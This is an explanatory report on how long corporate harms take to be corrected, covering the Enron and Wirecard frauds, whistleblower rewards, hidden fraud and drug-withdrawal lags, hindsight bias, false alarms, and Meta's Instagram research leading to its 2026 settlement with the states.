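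On 20 September 2000 Jonathan Weil questioned these profits in the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*. In October a friend mentioned the article to James Chanos, who ran a short-selling fund. Chanos read Enron's accounts, thought the company earned too little on its capital to justify its share price, and began selling the shares short in November.

Chanos also suggested that Bethany McLean, a reporter at *Fortune*, look at Enron's accounts. In her article of 5 March 2001, she asked how exactly Enron made its money. Dyck and colleagues cite a newspaper account of how the company responded before publication. Its chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, called her unethical, and three executives flew to New York to persuade her editors that she was wrong. Its chairman, Kenneth Lay, complained to the managing editor that *Fortune* was relying on a source who would profit if the share price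 fell. The source did stand to profit, but that had no bearing on whether the accounts were sound.

Skilling resigned on 14 August 2001. The next day Sherron Watkins, a vice-president, sent Lay an anonymous memo saying she feared that Enron would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Enron asked a law firm that had worked on some of the deals to look into her concerns, and the firm advised against a wider investigation. The public did not see the memo until January 2002, after the bankruptcy. Dyck and colleagues credit Weil's article with starting the exposure, although Watkins became famous as the Enron whistleblower.

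On 16 October 2001 Enron reported a quarterly loss of $618 million and cut its shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. Over the following days Rebecca Smith and John Emshwiller of the *Wall Street Journal* reported on partnerships run by Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, who had made millions from their deals with the company. The SEC opened an inquiry. On 8 November Enron corrected its accounts back to 1997, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy. Its shares, which had cost more than $90 in August 2000, were worth less than $1.

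Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which President Bush signed on 30 July 2002, nine days after the telephone company WorldCom went bankrupt in an even larger accounting scandal. The Act made executives certify their accounts, stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and created a board to supervise auditors. Among Dyck and colleagues' external cases, auditors exposed 6% of the frauds before the Act and 24% after it. That increase rests on only nine later cases, and auditors may also have become more careful after Arthur Andersen collapsed.

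### Wirecard

Wirecard processed card payments, at first mainly for pornography and gambling websites. It later claimed large profits from third parties in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, which supposedly processed payments on its behalf.

As early as 2008, an official of a German shareholders' association called Wirecard's accounts misleading. Prosecutors later pursued two men linked to the criticism for not disclosing that they stood to gain if the shares fell. Wirecard hired the accounting firm EY to carry out a special review, and EY then became its regular auditor. The affair probably made German officials more suspicious of later critics.

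In 2015 Dan McCrum of the *Financial Times* began a series of articles about inconsistencies in Wirecard's accounts. In February 2016 an anonymous research group called Zatarra accused the company of helping customers to launder money. The shares fell sharply, and the German financial regulator, BaFin, investigated the short sellers for market manipulation. The shares then recovered, and anyone who had shorted them at €40 in early 2016 would have been losing about €150 a share by September 2018, when Wirecard joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 largest listed companies.

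The best evidence came from Pav Gill, a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office. He had started an internal investigation into suspected forgery, and the company forced him out in 2018. He kept copies of the documents, and his mother contacted a journalist. On 30 January 2019 the *Financial Times* published its first article based on the documents, and the shares fell again.

BaFin responded by protecting Wirecard's share price. On 18 February it banned new short positions in the company for two months, citing a threat to market confidence. It was the first German ban of this kind for a single company. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against McCrum, his colleague Stefania Palma and several short sellers. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

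In October 2019 the *Financial Times* published internal documents listing customers of the partner in Dubai. Many of the listed customers had closed down or had never heard of the partner. Under pressure from investors, Wirecard hired KPMG, another accounting firm, to clear its name. KPMG reported on 28 April 2020 that it could not confirm that most of the profits Wirecard had reported from 2016 to 2018 were real.

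On 18 June Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion was missing from accounts in Asia, and it filed for insolvency a week later. Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* reports that all the documents for these accounts were forged and that about 50,000 shareholders lost €24 billion. They will probably get nothing back, according to MOZ's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026).

#### The trial

Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, and two other managers have been on trial in Munich since 8 December 2022. On 3 December 2026, the 298th hearing day, prosecutors were due to make their closing speech the following week and the court planned to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard*. The verdict date may slip, since the closing speech is already later than the 19 October start the presiding judge proposed in July for closing speeches, as reported in finanzen.at's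 *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026).

Braun says that the partner business was real and that others stole the profits without his knowledge. He blames Jan Marsalek, a former board member who fled in 2020. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran the Dubai office, has confirmed most of the charges, while the former chief accountant denies taking part. In September 2026 the presiding judge said the court had found no sign that the partner business ever existed, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026).

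Prosecutors put the damage at about €3 billion. Kurier reports that the judges are basing the sentence on at least €747 million in damage, and that Braun could receive up to 15 years in prison. He has spent more than six years in custody.

### Do rewards bring employees forward?

Gill's experience was typical. Ten of the 27 employee whistleblowers Dyck and colleagues studied stayed anonymous. Of those who were named, 82% were fired, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. One moved to five towns over the next ten years.

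American law does reward whistleblowers when a company defrauds the government. Under the False Claims Act, a person who brings useful evidence can sue on the government's behalf, in a case known as a qui tam suit, and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Three settled cases in the study paid whistleblowers $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, after five to ten years.

These suits are most relevant in industries that sell a lot to the government, such as healthcare. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds (41%) but only 19 of the 135 in other industries (14%). With so few healthcare cases, the true share there could plausibly be as low as 18% or as high as 67%, but even 18% is above the share in other industries. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for whether the industry was regulated and whether the company had fewer layers of management, which lets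 employees see more of what executives do.

Protecting whistleblowers without rewarding them seems to have had less effect. Sarbanes-Oxley protected whistleblowers from dismissal, yet the share of frauds exposed by employees fell from 18% before the Act to 13% after it. The later period had only five employee cases, so the fall could easily be chance, but there is no sign of an increase.

Rewards based on a share of the government's recovery give employees little financial reason to report small frauds. Suppose an employee expects to lose $2 million in future earnings by speaking up, and has a one-in-four chance of winning 15% of whatever the government recovers. The expected reward exceeds the loss only if the government would recover more than $53 million (2 / (0.25 × 0.15)).

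Companies worry that rewards encourage false accusations. Dyck and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing how often shareholder suits were frivolous in healthcare and in other industries. They counted a suit as frivolous if a judge dismissed it or it settled for under $3 million. By that measure, 13 of 30 suits were frivolous in healthcare (43%) and 272 of 471 elsewhere (58%). A gap of that size could be chance, and shareholder suits are an indirect measure of whether employees make false claims. NBER's *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007), a summary of the working paper, mentions another worry, that rewards could make colleagues distrust each other. The researchers knew of no sign of this in industries with qui tam suits, but thought it needed more study.

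In 2010, Congress extended rewards for whistleblowers to securities fraud. The SEC now pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when those exceed $1 million, and its largest single award, in 2023, was $279 million. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found in 2021 that stronger financial incentives under the False Claims Act led to more suits and to a larger share of suits ending in a settlement. If most of the extra suits had been worthless, the share that settled would probably have fallen. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies that the 2010 law newly exposed to whistleblower rewards with companies that similar state laws already covered, and concluded that the new rewards also deterred accounting fraud.

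### The four dates, and why fraud is faster

| | Enron | Wirecard |
|---|---|---|
| First internal knowledge | 1997 | 2015 |
| First public evidence | 2000 | 2015 |
| Forcing event | 2001 | 2020 |
| Effective remedy | 2001 | 2020 |
| Correction lag | 4 years | 5 years |

The people who commit a fraud know about it from the start, so the first date is when the false accounting began. For Enron, that is the first year whose accounts it later corrected. For Wirecard, it is the latest start date that prosecutors allege, and an earlier date would lengthen the lag. Weil and McLean did not accuse Enron of fraud or know about most of Fastow's deals, so the first public evidence could arguably date from October 2001. The year of contest would then count as secrecy, but the total lag would not change. In both cases, the remedy is the collapse that ended the false accounting.

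Fraud is faster to correct than harms like asbestos partly because its victims are investors, who can act on a suspicion. An asbestos worker had to prove in court that a particular product had made him ill. An investor who distrusts a company's accounts can sell her shares the same day, and a short seller can profit from a fall in the price without having to prove anything in court. If enough people sell, the price falls, and lenders and journalists start asking questions.

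Investors had much less reason to look for poisons, because a company can injure people for decades without losing money. If a short seller had bet against Johns-Manville in 1943, after learning that asbestos had apparently caused tumours in mice, he would have waited 39 years for the bankruptcy and paid to borrow the shares the whole time.

False accounts also become harder to maintain over time. If a company invents €100 million of profit every year and claims to keep it in the bank, it must show its auditor €100 million of nonexistent cash after one year and €500 million after five. The fraud fails once somebody checks with the bank. Asbestos dust did not put a similar growing strain on Johns-Manville's accounts until workers began to sue.

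A share price helps expose fraud only if people can bet against it and others take a drop seriously. At Wirecard, the rising price made early critics look wrong, and BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, treated the falling price as the problem. Bernard Madoff's fraud had no share price because he managed his clients' money privately. Harry Markopolos, an analyst at a rival firm, began warning the SEC in 2000 but had no shares to sell short. By Madoff's own account, the fraud began in the early 1990s. It continued until December 2008, when his clients tried to withdraw more money than he had.

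## How far do hindsight and selection distort the measured lags?

The measured lags could be off by decades, because they come from harms that somebody discovered, corrected and thought worth writing about. Leaving out hidden and unfinished cases makes correction look faster than it is, while hindsight and a preference for notorious failures make it look slower.

### Frauds that nobody catches

Enron's and Wirecard's frauds came to light within about five years, but nobody can measure the lag for a fraud that stays hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, as a natural experiment to estimate how many frauds stay hidden.

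About a fifth of large American public companies used Andersen in 2001. After Enron's collapse, these companies all had to find new auditors, and journalists, short sellers and investors searched them for the next scandal. Companies with other auditors faced less scrutiny. The researchers counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Hardly anyone had expected Andersen to fail, so its clients had no reason to commit less fraud beforehand.

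The calculation starts from a basic rule of probability:

Pr(fraud) = Pr(fraud and caught) / Pr(caught given fraud)

Researchers can observe the share of companies caught committing fraud, but not the detection likelihood, which is the share of frauds that come to light. Comparing the two groups of companies gets around this. In each group, the share of companies caught equals the share committing fraud multiplied by the detection likelihood. If fraud was equally common in both groups, dividing one group's result by the other's cancels out the share committing fraud. If the extra scrutiny also exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients, their detection likelihood was 1, which leaves:

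Pr(caught given fraud) = share of other companies caught / share of former Andersen clients caught

According to the published totals, auditors helped to expose frauds at 14 of 2,404 other companies (0.58%) and 7 of 353 former Andersen clients (1.98%), a ratio of 0.29. For companies that had to correct their accounts for more than clerical errors, the ratio is 0.34. Pooling the two measures gives 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), so normally about one fraud in three comes to light.

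In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were allegedly committing a securities fraud that shareholders later sued over. Dividing by the same 0.33 gives an estimate that about 10% of them were committing fraud.

#### How good are the assumptions?

The detection likelihood of 0.33 assumes that Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies, which Andersen's reputation makes hard to believe. If they had committed fraud twice as often, the true likelihood would be 0.66. But Dyck and colleagues found that Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any of eight measures of actual or likely misconduct between 1998 and 2000. The two groups also had similar rates of exposed misconduct between 2004 and 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded.

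The assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients is too strong. By one estimate, a quarter of them kept the same audit partner, who had moved to a new firm. If scrutiny exposed only 80% of their frauds, the true detection likelihood for other companies would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.26. Enron probably also made people more suspicious of companies that had never used Andersen, which would have raised their detection rate above normal. Both errors make the estimate too high. The researchers therefore treat 0.33 as an upper bound on detection, but that holds only if Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies.

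The count covered only 25 months, so some of the missing frauds might have surfaced later. If the scrutiny had merely brought discoveries forward, we would expect Andersen's former clients to have had fewer frauds left to find between 2004 and 2006, but they did not. This check used only about 50 cases for each measure of fraud, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

If only a third of frauds are discovered, the typical fraud has no discovery date, and the medians of one or two years in the previous section cover only the minority that were caught. Fraud is corrected faster than asbestos or lead only when someone catches it. Many of the other frauds probably end undetected, for example when real profits rise to match the invented ones.

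Toxic products have had no equivalent of Andersen's collapse, so nobody knows what share of their harms stays hidden. PFOA's harms might have stayed hidden much longer if a farmer's cattle had not died beside a landfill.

### Medicines withdrawn from sale

A list of completed corrections is also misleading about trends because it leaves out slow cases from recent years, which have not been corrected yet (right truncation).

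Suppose a lag is equally likely to be any whole number of years from 1 to 40, so the average is 20.5. Among harms that began 20 years ago, a researcher who counts only completed corrections will see lags of 1 to 20 years, with an average of 10.5. Correction will seem to have become almost twice as fast, even though the distribution of lags hasn't changed.

Medicines are useful for studying this effect because the dates of the first reported harm and the withdrawal are often public. In *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs to which deaths have been attributed*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015) identified 95 medicines that companies or regulators withdrew because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 47% stayed on sale everywhere for more than two years after the first reported death. The longest delay was for phenobarbital, a sedative that Sweden withdrew in 1985 after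 doctors reported a death in 1929. Onakpoya and colleagues found no improvement in these delays over 60 years.

In 2016 the same three researchers published a larger review of 462 medicines withdrawn because of any kind of adverse reaction. The median time from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, and again they found no consistent improvement among medicines launched after 1960. Rawson, in *Drug safety*, regrouped their data by launch date and concluded that the delay had fallen dramatically:

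| Launched | Medicines | Median years from first report to withdrawal | Middle half of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1961 | 187 | 16 | 6 to 28 |
| 1961–1975 | 128 | 5 | 1 to 11 |
| 1976–1990 | 75 | 2 | 0 to 6 |
| 1991–2013 | 69 | 1 | 0 to 2 |

Truncation must explain some of this fall. The review ended in 2013, so it could include a medicine launched in 2002 only if the medicine was withdrawn within 11 years, compared with 48 years for one launched in 1965.

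For the oldest medicines, the recorded delays tend to be too long instead. The review includes almost no withdrawals before 1953, so if doctors first reported a reaction in 1930, the recorded delay could hardly be shorter than 23 years. This inflates the median of 16 years, but probably not by much, because at most 73 of the 187 medicines had a relevant reaction reported before 1961.

#### How much of the fall is real?

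The quartiles in Rawson's table allow a rough check. Of the medicines launched between 1961 and 1975, a quarter had delays of one year or less, half had delays of five years or less, and three-quarters had delays of 11 years or less. If delays for the newest medicines followed the same pattern but truncation removed every delay longer than 11 years, the median of the remaining cases would be the 37.5th percentile of the original group. That is halfway between the 25th percentile (one year) and the 50th (five years), or about three years.

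The actual median for the newest medicines was one year. Truncation alone could have produced that figure only by removing every delay longer than five years, which is hard to believe for medicines launched in the 1990s. Truncation might therefore explain about half of the fall from five years to one. It explains even less of the fall from five to two, because medicines launched between 1976 and 1990 had at least 23 years to appear on the list.

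The rest of the fall may not mean that regulators became faster. They might now handle the slow, disputed cases through warnings and restrictions, which would keep those cases off a list of withdrawals. For example, European regulators withdrew the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, while the United States restricted it. The types of harm may also have changed. In the 2015 study, the average delay was 13 years for deaths from overdoses and four years for deaths at normal doses.

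If a company first learned of a harm in 2005, any correction completed by 2026 took at most 21 years. The nine-year lag for Vale's dams and the 13-year lag for Bangladeshi factories are therefore not evidence that correction is faster now than it was for leaded petrol.

### Cases that have not ended

Some harms have no end date. Onakpoya and colleagues found 16 medicines that were still on sale in some countries although at least two others had withdrawn them because of deaths. Norway and Sweden first withdrew the painkiller metamizole in 1974, 22 years after the first reported death, but Sweden reintroduced it in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999. Measuring the lag to the first withdrawal anywhere gives 22 years but leaves out every country where people still take the drug.

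Climate change is a much larger unfinished case. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes found that 63% to 83% of the projections Exxon's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 accurately predicted later warming. On average, the scientists expected about 0.2°C of warming per decade. ExxonMobil disputes the conclusion that it "knew". Independent scientists' projections were about as good, so the company was not hiding knowledge that only it had.

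Measured from 1977, when an Exxon scientist briefed the company's executives on the greenhouse effect, the lag had reached 49 years by 2026, already longer than the 47 years for asbestosis in the United States. It has no end date, because the world's annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have roughly doubled since 1977.

#### What survival analysis does

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They do not know how long those patients will live, only that each survived at least until the study ended. Statisticians call such cases censored, and survival analysis uses the partial information they provide.

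Suppose there are five harms. Companies corrected three of them after 10, 20 and 40 years. The other two are still running after 15 and 49 years. The usual method, named after the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier, works through the corrections in order:

1. At 10 years, all five harms are still running and one ends. The estimated share lasting longer than 10 years is 4/5, or 80%.
2. At 15 years, one harm drops out of the calculation because nobody can follow it further. The estimate does not change.
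3. At 20 years, three harms are still under observation and one ends. The share falls to 80% × 2/3, or 53%.
4. At 40 years, two remain and one ends. The share falls to 53% × 1/2, or 27%.

The share first drops below half at 40 years, so that is the estimated median lag. The three finished cases alone would give a median of 20 years.

The method assumes that an unfinished case has the same prospects as other cases that have lasted as long. This is doubtful for climate change, because replacing fossil fuels is far harder than replacing asbestos insulation. So 49 years of delay is probably a weaker guide than usual to how much longer correction will take.

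Survival analysis also requires a list of the unfinished cases. It could not by itself correct the selection bias in the list of withdrawn medicines, because that list omits medicines that caused serious reactions but stayed on sale everywhere.

### What hindsight does to "knowledge"

Once people know how an event turned out, they tend to think the outcome was easier to predict than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments on this effect, now called hindsight bias. Participants read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the chances of four outcomes. Those who did not know the result gave the British about a 34% chance of victory, while those who had been told that the British won gave them about 57%. When Fischhoff told some participants that a different outcome had occurred, they rated that outcome as more likely too.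 Asking participants to answer as if they did not know the outcome did not remove the effect.

In another experiment that year, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow, and later asked them to recall their predictions. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually gave.

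Hindsight bias can mainly distort the date of first internal knowledge. A historian reading a worried memo from 1950 knows, unlike the manager who received it, whether the product turned out to be harmful. The European Environment Agency asked its contributors to date the first credible scientific early warning in each case, and such a warning is easier to recognize once the harm is certain. In the conclusions to its first volume, the agency accepted that people sometimes could not have foreseen the consequences of inaction.

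#### How lawyers' selection adds to the problem

Lawyers can make a company's suspicion look like knowledge even when they quote its documents accurately. Suppose a company makes 200 chemicals, of which 10 are harmful. Its scientists write alarming memos about 8 of the harmful chemicals and 19 of the 190 harmless ones, one memo per chemical. A manager who receives one of these 27 memos should put the chance that the chemical is harmful at about 30% (8/27). Years later, people sue over the harmful chemicals, and their lawyers find the eight memos that proved right. The 19 mistaken memos stay in the files because nobody sues over the harmless chemicals.

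DuPont's survey of eight pregnancies among workers exposed to PFOA raised concerns about birth defects, but the C8 Science Panel did not find a link. If it had, the survey would now look like proof that DuPont knew of the harm.

The start dates used here require only reasonable grounds for concern, which a 30% chance of serious harm provides, so hindsight does less damage to them than it would to a claim that the company was certain. But the choice of threshold matters a great deal:

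| Harm in the United States | Lag from reasonable concern | Lag from strong published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking and lung cancer | 37–45 years (from 1953) | 26–34 years (from 1964) |
| Asbestos and lung cancer | 37 years (from 1943) | 25 years (from 1955) |
| Leaded petrol | 58 years (from 1922) | 1 year (from 1979) |
| PFOA | 45 years (from 1970) | 3 years (from 2012) |

The later dates are those of the Surgeon General's report, Doll's asbestos study, Needleman's study of children and the last of the C8 Science Panel's findings. Measuring the lag only from when the evidence was strong shortens it by roughly a quarter for tobacco, but makes leaded petrol and PFOA look like quick corrections.

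Measuring lags only from the arrival of strong evidence would be unfair, because a company could shorten its lag by avoiding research or hiding the results. Strong evidence came late partly because industry funded most of the research on leaded petrol and DuPont kept its PFOA findings private. Counting from when there was a reasonable question is a better way to measure delay, but it means the 58 years for leaded petrol are time since that question, not since proof.

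### Were the other warnings false alarms?

Anyone who studies only warnings that proved right will tend to think that every warning deserved action. The European Environment Agency acknowledges that in most of its cases, regulators failed to act on a real harm. While preparing the first volume, its editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but received none they considered suitable.

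For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, sorted the 88 alleged false alarms mentioned earlier. They counted a false alarm as genuine only if a regulator had acted on it and scientists later had at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist. Their full list breaks down as follows:

- 32 cases were still undecided.
- 28 were real risks.
- 11 were alarms on which no regulator acted.
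- 7 were cases where critics had considered only some of the risks.
- 6 were cases where reducing one risk could increase another.
- 4 were genuine false alarms.

Hansen and Tickner's numbers are too uncertain to support their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between". Among the 64 cases in the list that were real, undecided or false, the share of false alarms could range from 6% (4 cases), if every undecided risk eventually proves real, to 56% (36 cases), if none does.

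The definition leaves out false alarms that spread through courts or the press. Bendectin, the morning sickness drug, counts as an unregulated alarm. Its manufacturer stopped selling it in 1983 because of lawsuits, although good evidence that it caused birth defects never emerged. Pregnant women in the United States had no approved replacement until 2013. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism is in the same category because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, but vaccination rates in Britain still fell.

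#### Wildavsky's case

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought false alarms were common. In *But Is It True?* (1995), he examined a series of environmental scares and found the evidence for most of them weak or exaggerated. He had argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer largely by trying new things and correcting mistakes. If a regulator demands proof of safety in advance, people may die for lack of a product that nobody was allowed to develop.

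Seven of the 88 cases cite Wildavsky. Hansen and Tickner judged five to be real risks, one undecided and one a trade-off between risks, but they were asking a slightly different question from Wildavsky. He argued that acid rain did little damage to American forests, crops or lakes. A federal assessment in 1996 found that it had harmed some sensitive forests, mainly spruce and fir at high altitude, but that most forest ecosystems were not known to be affected. Hansen and Tickner therefore counted acid rain as a real risk. Wildavsky could reply that a risk can be real and still too small to justify the cost of regulation.

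The list, including its four genuine false alarms, cannot test his argument about products that never existed, because a count of mistaken regulations leaves out the medicines or pesticides that companies gave up on.

False alarms also take time to correct. Hansen and Tickner suggest that people can quickly catch over-regulation, which was true of swine flu. The American government began its vaccination campaign in 1976 and suspended it that December, after about 40 million people had been vaccinated and doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The other false alarms took longer to correct. The FDA withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968 and did not allow irradiation of spices until 1983. Congress required a cancer warning on saccharin in 1977 and repealed the requirement 23 years later, in 2000.

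Warnings that led to quick, cheap action are just as easy to overlook. In the late 1970s scientists worried that nitrites, which prevent botulism in cured meat, could form cancer-causing chemicals called nitrosamines. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture ordered bacon producers to use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of nitrosamines. Critics remember the episode as a scare, but it could equally be a correction that never became famous because it worked.

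### What sample would give an unbiased lag?

An unbiased study would start with warnings rather than disasters. One possible source is the thousands of substantial-risk notices that American companies have sent the EPA under the Toxic Substances Control Act. Researchers could:

1. Choose notices at random from each year, without looking at what happened to the chemical.
2. Ask people who do not know the outcome to date the company's knowledge, using all the relevant files rather than a selection made by lawyers.
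3. Follow every case for the same number of years, and include the unfinished ones through survival analysis.
4. Record separately whether each case ended in an effective remedy, proved to be a false alarm, or ended because the product disappeared for other reasons.

If one notice in ten pointed to a real harm, a sample of 1,000 notices would provide about 100 lags. It would also show how many false alarms regulators would have to tolerate to act on those harms earlier, which a collection of disasters cannot show.

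Even this sample would miss any harm that a company never reported, and DuPont's failure to report its PFOA findings shows that companies can withhold what they know. Finding those harms would require inspecting the archives of randomly chosen companies. Few companies would agree to that, so the best opportunities may come from events like Andersen's collapse, which bring scrutiny to many companies for reasons unrelated to their own conduct.

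## How long did correction take when the cause was a social media feed?

Correcting Instagram has taken about seven years and is unfinished. By 2019 researchers at its owner, Meta (then called Facebook), had found that many teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies thought Instagram made them feel worse. In August 2026 Meta agreed to restrict how teenagers use Instagram and Facebook, and it has until late February 2027 to make the main changes. Its engineers had built versions of most of these changes years earlier.

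### How a feed-ranking system works

A social media feed is an automated optimizer. When someone opens the app, the system goes through roughly these steps:

1. It collects posts that the person could see, from accounts they follow and from strangers.
2. For each post, it predicts how likely the person is to like it, comment on it, share it or keep watching. The predictions come from what this person and similar users did before.
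3. It multiplies each prediction by a weight that the designers have chosen, adds up the results, and shows the posts with the highest scores first.
4. It records what the person does, and uses that to improve later predictions.

Suppose a like counts for 1 point, and the designers are deciding how much a comment should count for:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts 15 | Score if a comment counts 2 |
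|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Political argument | 5% | 4% | 0.65 | 0.13 |

Lowering the weight puts the photo ahead of the argument. The designers changed one number and did not have to review any posts. They can try a new weight on a small share of users, compare the results with everyone else's, and extend it to the whole platform within days.

According to leaked internal documents, Facebook began giving an emoji reaction five times the weight of a like in 2017 when ranking posts in its feed, and cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero in 2020. Days after the American election that November, it temporarily gave more weight to news publishers it rated as reliable.

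Personalized feeds deliver content "based on a prediction of what will keep the user on the platform", according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026). Meta says it tries to show people what they find valuable. Whatever Meta's intention, ranking increases use. In a 2020 experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some consenting adults a chronological feed for three months. Those adults spent roughly a fifth less time on Facebook, and about a tenth less on Instagram, than people who kept the usual ranking.

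The feed's ranking score doesn't measure how people feel afterwards unless the designers add a term for it. If a girl who dislikes her body lingers on posts about dieting, the feed will tend to show her more of them. Each post may be harmless by itself, so the problem is hard to fix by deleting content.

### What Meta's own studies measured

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing documents from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The research had reached top executives, and a 2020 presentation to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg cited it.

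The slide overstated the finding. The researchers had asked teenagers how Instagram affected problems they already had, and about a third of the girls with body image problems said it made those problems worse. If 40% of girls had such problems, that would be about 13% of all girls. Facebook pointed out that for 11 other problems, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who had them said Instagram helped than said it hurt. It also said some of the research drew on only 40 teenagers.

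Surveys like these cannot establish cause, because a girl may blame Instagram for a feeling she would have had anyway, or fail to notice a real effect. But the surveys easily meet this report's threshold of reasonable grounds for concern.

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, worked on a 2021 survey that found that 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. According to KMUW's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), he later testified that internal studies showed young people had harmful experiences far more often than Meta publicly acknowledged.

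Meta's public figures mostly gave the share of views that were of content that broke its rules, which can be tiny even when many people are affected. Suppose one view in 2,000 shows something abusive, and a teenager sees 2,000 posts a week. If the abuse is spread at random, the teenager's chance of seeing at least one abusive post that week is 1 − (1999/2000)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, which a parent would probably rather know than the equally accurate one in 2,000.

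#### The deactivation study

Court filings that became public in November 2025 describe an experiment called Project Mercury, which Meta ran with the survey company Nielsen in 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the filings, Meta ended the project and told staff that negative media coverage of the company had influenced the results. One researcher objected that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that keeping quiet would look like what tobacco companies had done.

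Meta says it stopped the research because the method was flawed. The objection has some merit, because people know whether they have stopped using an app, and if they expect to feel better they may report that they do. A week is also short, and the result was about Facebook users in general rather than teenagers on Instagram. But Meta was well placed to run a longer study with a better design.

Outside researchers, Hunt Allcott and colleagues, have since published a much larger study, which followed about 35,000 American users before the 2020 election. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only one week. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.04 and came mainly from women under 25. Meta took part in the research, but the participants were adults, and an election campaign is an unusual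 time to leave social media.

### Do feeds harm adolescents?

Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms adolescents. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media largely caused the rise in teenage depression since the early 2010s. The psychologist Candice Odgers replies that most studies find weak associations or none, and that young people who are already unhappy may use social media more. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

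The harm from social media, if it exists, is diffuse, and much of the dispute is over how to interpret small average effects. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being, which is a correlation of about 0.06. As with lead and IQ scores, a small change in the average can matter. If social media worsened mood by 0.06 standard deviations, and 10% of teenagers would otherwise be above the threshold for depression, the share would rise to about 11.1%, or some 220,000 extra cases among 20 million teenagers.

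Experiments on individuals may also miss part of the effect, because a teenager who quits Instagram alone still has friends who make plans there. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin avoided this problem by comparing American colleges that received Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations on average after Facebook arrived. The study covered only college students, and it is weak evidence about ranking because Facebook had no ranked feed for most of that period.

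The evidence that Instagram hurts some teenagers is fairly good, but the evidence that it caused the overall rise in depression is much weaker.

### From the leak to the trial

Nearly every attorney general in the country joined an investigation of Meta that began in 2021, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice. A coalition of states sued the company on 24 October 2023, alleging that it had designed its apps to hook young people, misled the public about the risks, and illegally collected data from children under 13.

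Meta's main legal defense was Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The states replied that they were suing over Meta's own design choices and statements. Massachusetts's highest court accepted a version of this argument in April 2026 and let that state's case proceed.

Two juries had already found against Meta that March:

- On 24 March a New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law. At the maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty was $375 million. The state had accused Meta of exposing children to predators and hiding what it knew about addiction. Meta said it disagreed and would appeal, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*.
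- On 25 March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million.

The states' own trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Béjar was the first witness. On 25 August the states questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and the next day Meta settled. It denies the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

### What Meta agreed to

Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and nearly $5 billion more if its rivals reach similar agreements, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings announces largest Big Tech settlement in history* (2026). Some press reports give a total of $18 billion because they add a separate Texas settlement of more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The guaranteed $12.1 billion includes $459 million for older privacy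 claims over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data. The guaranteed payments equal roughly ten weeks of Meta's profit, which was about $16 billion in the previous quarter.

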